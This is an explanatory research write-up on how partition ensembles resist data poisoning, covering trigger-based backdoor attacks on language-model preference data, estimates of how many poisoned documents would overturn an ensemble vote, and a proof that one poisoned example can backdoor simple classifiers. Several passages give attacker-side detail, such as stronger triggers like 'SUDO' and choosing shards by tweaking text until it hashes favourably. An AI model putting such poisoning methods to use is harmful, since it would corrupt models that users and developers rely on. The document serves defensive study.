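An ensemble can resist far more poisoned examples than it can certify against, because most real attacks need many of them to compromise even one member model. In a test on language models, about 14,000 poisoned examples had little effect on an ensemble of 20 models, which can certify against at most nine. But that attack was fairly weak, so the result doesn't show how the ensemble would do against a stronger one.

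### Fourteen thousand poisoned examples against 20 members

Ghitu and Wicker poisoned their human preference data with an attack from *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on this kind of data. The attacker adds the trigger "What do you think?" to a prompt and rewrites the preferred reply so that it mentions a target: Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. A model trained on enough of these examples should mention the target whenever a prompt contains the trigger.

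Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the examples. When Fu and colleagues sampled 10% of the same dataset, they got between 13,285 and 14,689 poisoned examples, depending on the target. The count was therefore around 14,000, or about 700 per member. That is roughly 1,600 times the highest possible certified radius. (The gap is even wider if each altered example counts as two changes.)

The table compares one model trained on all the data with the vote of 20 ensemble members. Each figure is the percentage-point increase in how often triggered replies mention the target, relative to a model trained on clean data.

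| Pretrained base | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 48.9 → 5.7 | 47.0 → 1.9 | 37.1 → 3.0 | 15.7 → 0 |
| Gemma2-2B | 13.3 → 1.1 | 5.9 → 1.6 | 8.4 → 0.9 | 3.3 → 0.4 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 31.1 → 1.9 | 32.3 → 1.5 | 11.9 → 0.2 | 40.5 → 2.9 |

These results are for a sampling temperature of 0.8. The ensemble also did better in all 12 comparisons at 0.25, which makes the models' output less random.

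Even the worst ensemble result, 5.7 points for Tesla, may not reflect a working backdoor. Without the trigger, that ensemble's rate of mentioning Tesla differed from the clean model's by 6.4 points. If this was an increase, as seems likely, the ensemble mentioned Tesla slightly more often in general, and the trigger did not increase the rate further.

Neither the percentage nor the number of poisoned examples readily explains why the attack failed. Splitting the data doesn't change the percentage of poison, so each member's shard was still about 10% poisoned. Each member had far fewer poisoned examples than the single model, but 700 is well above the 50 to 90 that trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages.

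The voting rule probably explains part of it. Suppose every member would mention Tesla in half of its replies, but in different places. At any token, two or three members might start the word while the others continue the sentence, so Tesla would lose every vote. The single models' results fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature reduced their attack success in all 12 cases (from 48.9 to 34.2 points for OLMo-1B and Tesla), which suggests that the target was often not the most likely next word. Voting would give much less protection against a backdoor that makes every member start its reply in the same way, for example by agreeing to a harmful request.

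The members may also have learned less overall. Each trained for only 250 steps, a twentieth of the single model's total, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 100. With 80 examples per step, an OLMo-1B member processed poisoned examples about 2,000 times, compared with about 40,000 for the single model. Ghitu and Wicker don't report how helpful the ensemble's replies were or how often individual members mentioned the target. Without those figures, it's impossible to tell whether the ensemble resisted the poison or its members generally failed to learn.

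An attack's strength also depends on its trigger. Fu and colleagues tried eight triggers for the Tesla attack, with 3% of the data poisoned. On Llama-3-8B, "What do you think?" raised mentions of Tesla by 5.6 points, while "SUDO" raised them by 96.6 and "energy saving mode" by 93.6. An attacker would choose one of the stronger triggers, but nobody has published a test of those against a partition ensemble of language models.

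### How many documents would win the vote?

A rough estimate shows why an ensemble can do better than its certificate. Suppose a member needs $q$ poisoned documents in its own shard before it is backdoored. To control a majority of $S$ members, where $S$ is odd, the attacker needs

$$r \approx q \times \frac{S+1}{2}.$$

This assumes the attacker can choose which shard each document lands in and puts none in the other members' shards. If the documents land at random, all the shards get about the same number, and most members don't reach $q$ until the total is about $qS$. Choosing shards therefore only about halves the number of documents the attacker needs.

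The table uses 250 poisoned documents, the number that backdoored every model in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. It also shows the result for 125, because some of those models began producing gibberish after about that many.

| Members | Certified at most | Attacker chooses shards, q = 125 | Attacker chooses shards, q = 250 | Random shards, q = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 250 | 500 | 750 |
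| 5 | 2 | 375 | 750 | 1,250 |
| 20 | 9 | 1,375 | 2,750 | 5,000 |
| 51 | 25 | 3,250 | 6,500 | 12,750 |
| 501 | 250 | 31,375 | 62,750 | 125,250 |

Only the second column is a guarantee. The others are estimates for one kind of attack.

An ensemble of three members costs much less than one of 501 and would probably stop the 250-document gibberish attack, even though it can certify against only one document. If the 250 poisoned documents land at random in three shards, each shard gets about 83, fewer than the 100 that failed at every model size. The chance that any shard gets more than 100 is about 3%, and the chance that two do is negligible. A third of the training text for a 13-billion-parameter model is enough for a model with about 4.3 billion parameters, which is within the range of sizes that the experiments covered.

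That protection disappears if the attacker can choose each document's shard and 125 documents are enough to compromise one member, because 250 documents can then compromise two of the three members. If the hash function is public, the attacker can easily choose a shard by changing a word here and there until the document hashes to it, which takes three tries on average. The defender can prevent this by using the randomly weighted hash that Wang and Feizi proposed and drawing the weights only after collecting the data.

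An attacker who knows about the ensemble can also post more. At the success rate Graf and colleagues estimated for comment sections, getting 750 documents into the corpus would take about 580,000 attempts, which is within the range they considered feasible. Getting 125,250 in would take nearly 100 million.

The estimate doesn't explain Ghitu and Wicker's result. With $q = 250$, about 5,000 poisoned examples should have been enough to overwhelm 20 members, and they used 14,000. The obvious reason is that the figure of 250 comes from attacks that cause gibberish through pretraining data, not attacks that cause product mentions through preference data. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that the second kind can take thousands of examples. When they poisoned 3% of the data, or more than 4,000 examples, OLMo-1B mentioned Tesla only 0.8 points more often. But Qwen1.5-4B rose by 58.9 points in the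 same test, a larger rise than in Ghitu and Wicker's test, which used over three times as much poison. The training set-ups evidently differ too much for one study's threshold to be used in the other.

### A check against image classifiers

Older experiments on photographs test the estimate better because they varied both the number of members and the amount of poison. In 2023, Wang and Feizi planted backdoors in ensembles of 3 to 16 members trained on the 1.28 million small ImageNet photographs. They put a black square in the centre of randomly chosen training images and changed their labels to the attacker's class. They then added the square to all 50,000 test images and counted how many the ensemble assigned to that class.

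The table shows their results for a square of a single pixel, sorted by the average number of poisoned images per member.

| Members | Poisoned images in total | Poisoned images per member | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,281 | 80 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 3,843 | 240 | 2.1% |
| 4 | 1,281 | 320 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 384 | 384 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1,281 | 427 | 15.5% |
| 9 | 3,843 | 427 | 16.9% |
| 7 | 3,843 | 549 | 29.1% |
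| 4 | 3,843 | 961 | 66.9% |
| 1 | 1,281 | 1,281 | 67.4% |
| 3 | 3,843 | 1,281 | 75.0% |

The number of poisoned images per member predicts the ensembles' results well. The ensembles of three and nine members did almost equally badly with 427 poisoned images per member, although the ensemble of nine had a third as much clean data per member. This supports the estimate's basic assumption that the attacker needs separate poisoned examples for each member.

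The single models don't fit the pattern so neatly. One model trained on everything almost completely resisted 384 poisoned images, while an ensemble with only 320 per member was already fooled nine times as often. With 1,281 per member, an ensemble of three also did slightly worse than a single model. Members trained on less data therefore seem to be somewhat easier to capture, and an estimate that uses the single-model threshold for $q$ will be too optimistic. (Wang and Feizi also made the members smaller as their number grew, so model size may be part of the cause.)

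The one-pixel trigger is hard to learn. The ensembles gave much less protection when the trigger was a square of 16 by 16 pixels, a sixteenth of the image. Thirty-two poisoned images fooled a single model 70% of the time and an ensemble of 16 models 23% of the time. But 64, or four per member, fooled the ensemble 57% of the time, and 384 fooled it about as often as the single model (97% against 98%). The certified radius of 16 members is at most seven, so the ensemble resisted somewhat more poison than it certified, but the margin was small because each member was so easy to poison.

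An ensemble gets this extra protection when an attack becomes less successful as the training set shrinks and the percentage of poison stays the same, a condition Wang and Feizi call "poisoning overfitting". If only the percentage mattered, an ensemble wouldn't help, since every shard has about the same percentage as the whole dataset. The condition holds when an attack needs a roughly constant number of examples. Souly and colleagues found this for language models, and although it makes large models look very vulnerable, it also gives ensembles their practical advantage.

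The ensembles in these tests took little computation to train. Wang and Feizi divided the width of each network's layers by the square root of the number of members, which should keep the total computation roughly constant. Training all 16 members took 2.9 hours on one GPU, compared with 5.3 for the single model. Classifying the test images took 78 seconds instead of 14, because networks this narrow no longer get the full speed-up from reduced width. The bigger drawback was the lost accuracy, about two-thirds with 16 members. A defender who cares only about empirical protection would therefore want as few members as possible.

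### Small shards and scattered votes

The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to GPT-3.5-turbo suggests that language models are only slightly easier to capture when they are fine-tuned on less data. Under this formula, splitting 100,000 examples into 501 shards of about 200 lowers the number of poisoned examples needed to capture each model by about eight. Their formula for Llama 3.1 lowers it by about five. Both formulas are extrapolated here below the smallest dataset tested, which had 1,000 examples.

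The order of the data can make a larger difference. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, 20 poisoned examples at the beginning implanted a backdoor that survived the clean training that followed, but 20 at the end were too few to implant it. The attack needed fewer poisoned examples when 1,000 clean examples came before them than when 10,000 did. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. It gives defenders another reason not to assume that a threshold measured on a large dataset also applies to a small shard.

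For pretraining, the estimate is least certain for the largest ensemble, because each of its 501 members might have only about 26 million parameters, far fewer than the smallest model Souly and colleagues tested.

An attacker may not need to control a majority of the ensemble. Suppose 125 of 501 members answer a question correctly and no wrong answer gets more than 25 votes. An attacker who can identify those 125 members needs to change only 63 of their votes, which leaves 62 for the right answer and 63 for the attacker's. At 250 poisoned documents per member, that takes 15,750 documents, compared with 62,750 to control a majority of 251.

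The opposite can happen when the attacker's votes are scattered. In the gibberish attack, the poisoned documents contain tokens drawn at random from a large vocabulary, so they don't train backdoored members to output the same token. If 400 of 501 members voted for random tokens and the other 101 all voted for the same sensible one, the sensible one would win easily. Token voting may therefore withstand this attack even when most members are backdoored. An attacker could get around this by using the same string in every poisoned document.

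### One poisoned example can be enough

All these estimates depend on $q$ being large. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one poisoned example is enough for some simple models. It would therefore be risky to build a large $q$ into the certificate, for example by assuming that nobody can capture a member with fewer than 50 documents.

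The easiest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is at least zero. The attacker picks a random direction in the space of inputs and adds one example far out in that direction, labelled "yes". When inputs have many features, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to all the clean examples, so the clean examples have little influence on the weights in that direction.

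Training penalizes every example whose score is not at least one on the correct side of zero. Suppose the poisoned example has length $\ell$ and training ended with its score still below one. In the optimal classifier, it would then contribute $C\ell$ to the weight along its own direction, where $C$ sets how heavily training penalizes errors. The $n$ clean examples could pull the other way by at most $Cn\tau R$, where $R$ is the greatest length of a clean example and $\tau$ limits how closely any of them aligns with the chosen direction. The score of the poisoned example would be at least $\ell$ times the difference. If

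$$C\ell\,(\ell - n\tau R) > 1,$$

that score is above one, which contradicts the starting assumption. So a long enough poisoned example always ends up with a score of at least one. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a large enough multiple of the same vector to any input, and the answer becomes "yes".

The attacker needs to know only a few general facts about the training data, such as its size and range, and doesn't need to see any of it. Peinemann and colleagues extend the proof to neural networks with several layers, under stricter conditions. In their experiments, one poisoned example made the classifiers give the attacker's answer to every triggered test input. One classifier was a network with five hidden layers, trained on 50,000 photographs to tell vehicles from animals. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell modestly in some cases.

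Partitioning makes this attack easier. The length a poisoned example needs grows with $n$, the number of clean examples, and each ensemble member trains on only a fraction of them. A poisoned example too short to affect a single model trained on all the data could still capture the member that trains on it.

This doesn't prove that one document can backdoor a language model. The attack requires choosing the input vector freely, but text consists of tokens from a fixed list, and an attacker can't scale their vectors arbitrarily. The trigger can also be conspicuous. For the photographs, it was about four times as large as the largest normal image. Peinemann and colleagues didn't test language models or study whether a filter would catch the poisoned example.

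The proof rules out a general claim that one example among thousands can't matter. The 100 documents that failed in pretraining all used one design, and a better design might need far fewer. Unless a defender can prove how much poison each member withstands, overturning a unanimous vote of 501 members could take anywhere from 251 documents, if one is enough for each member, to tens of thousands.
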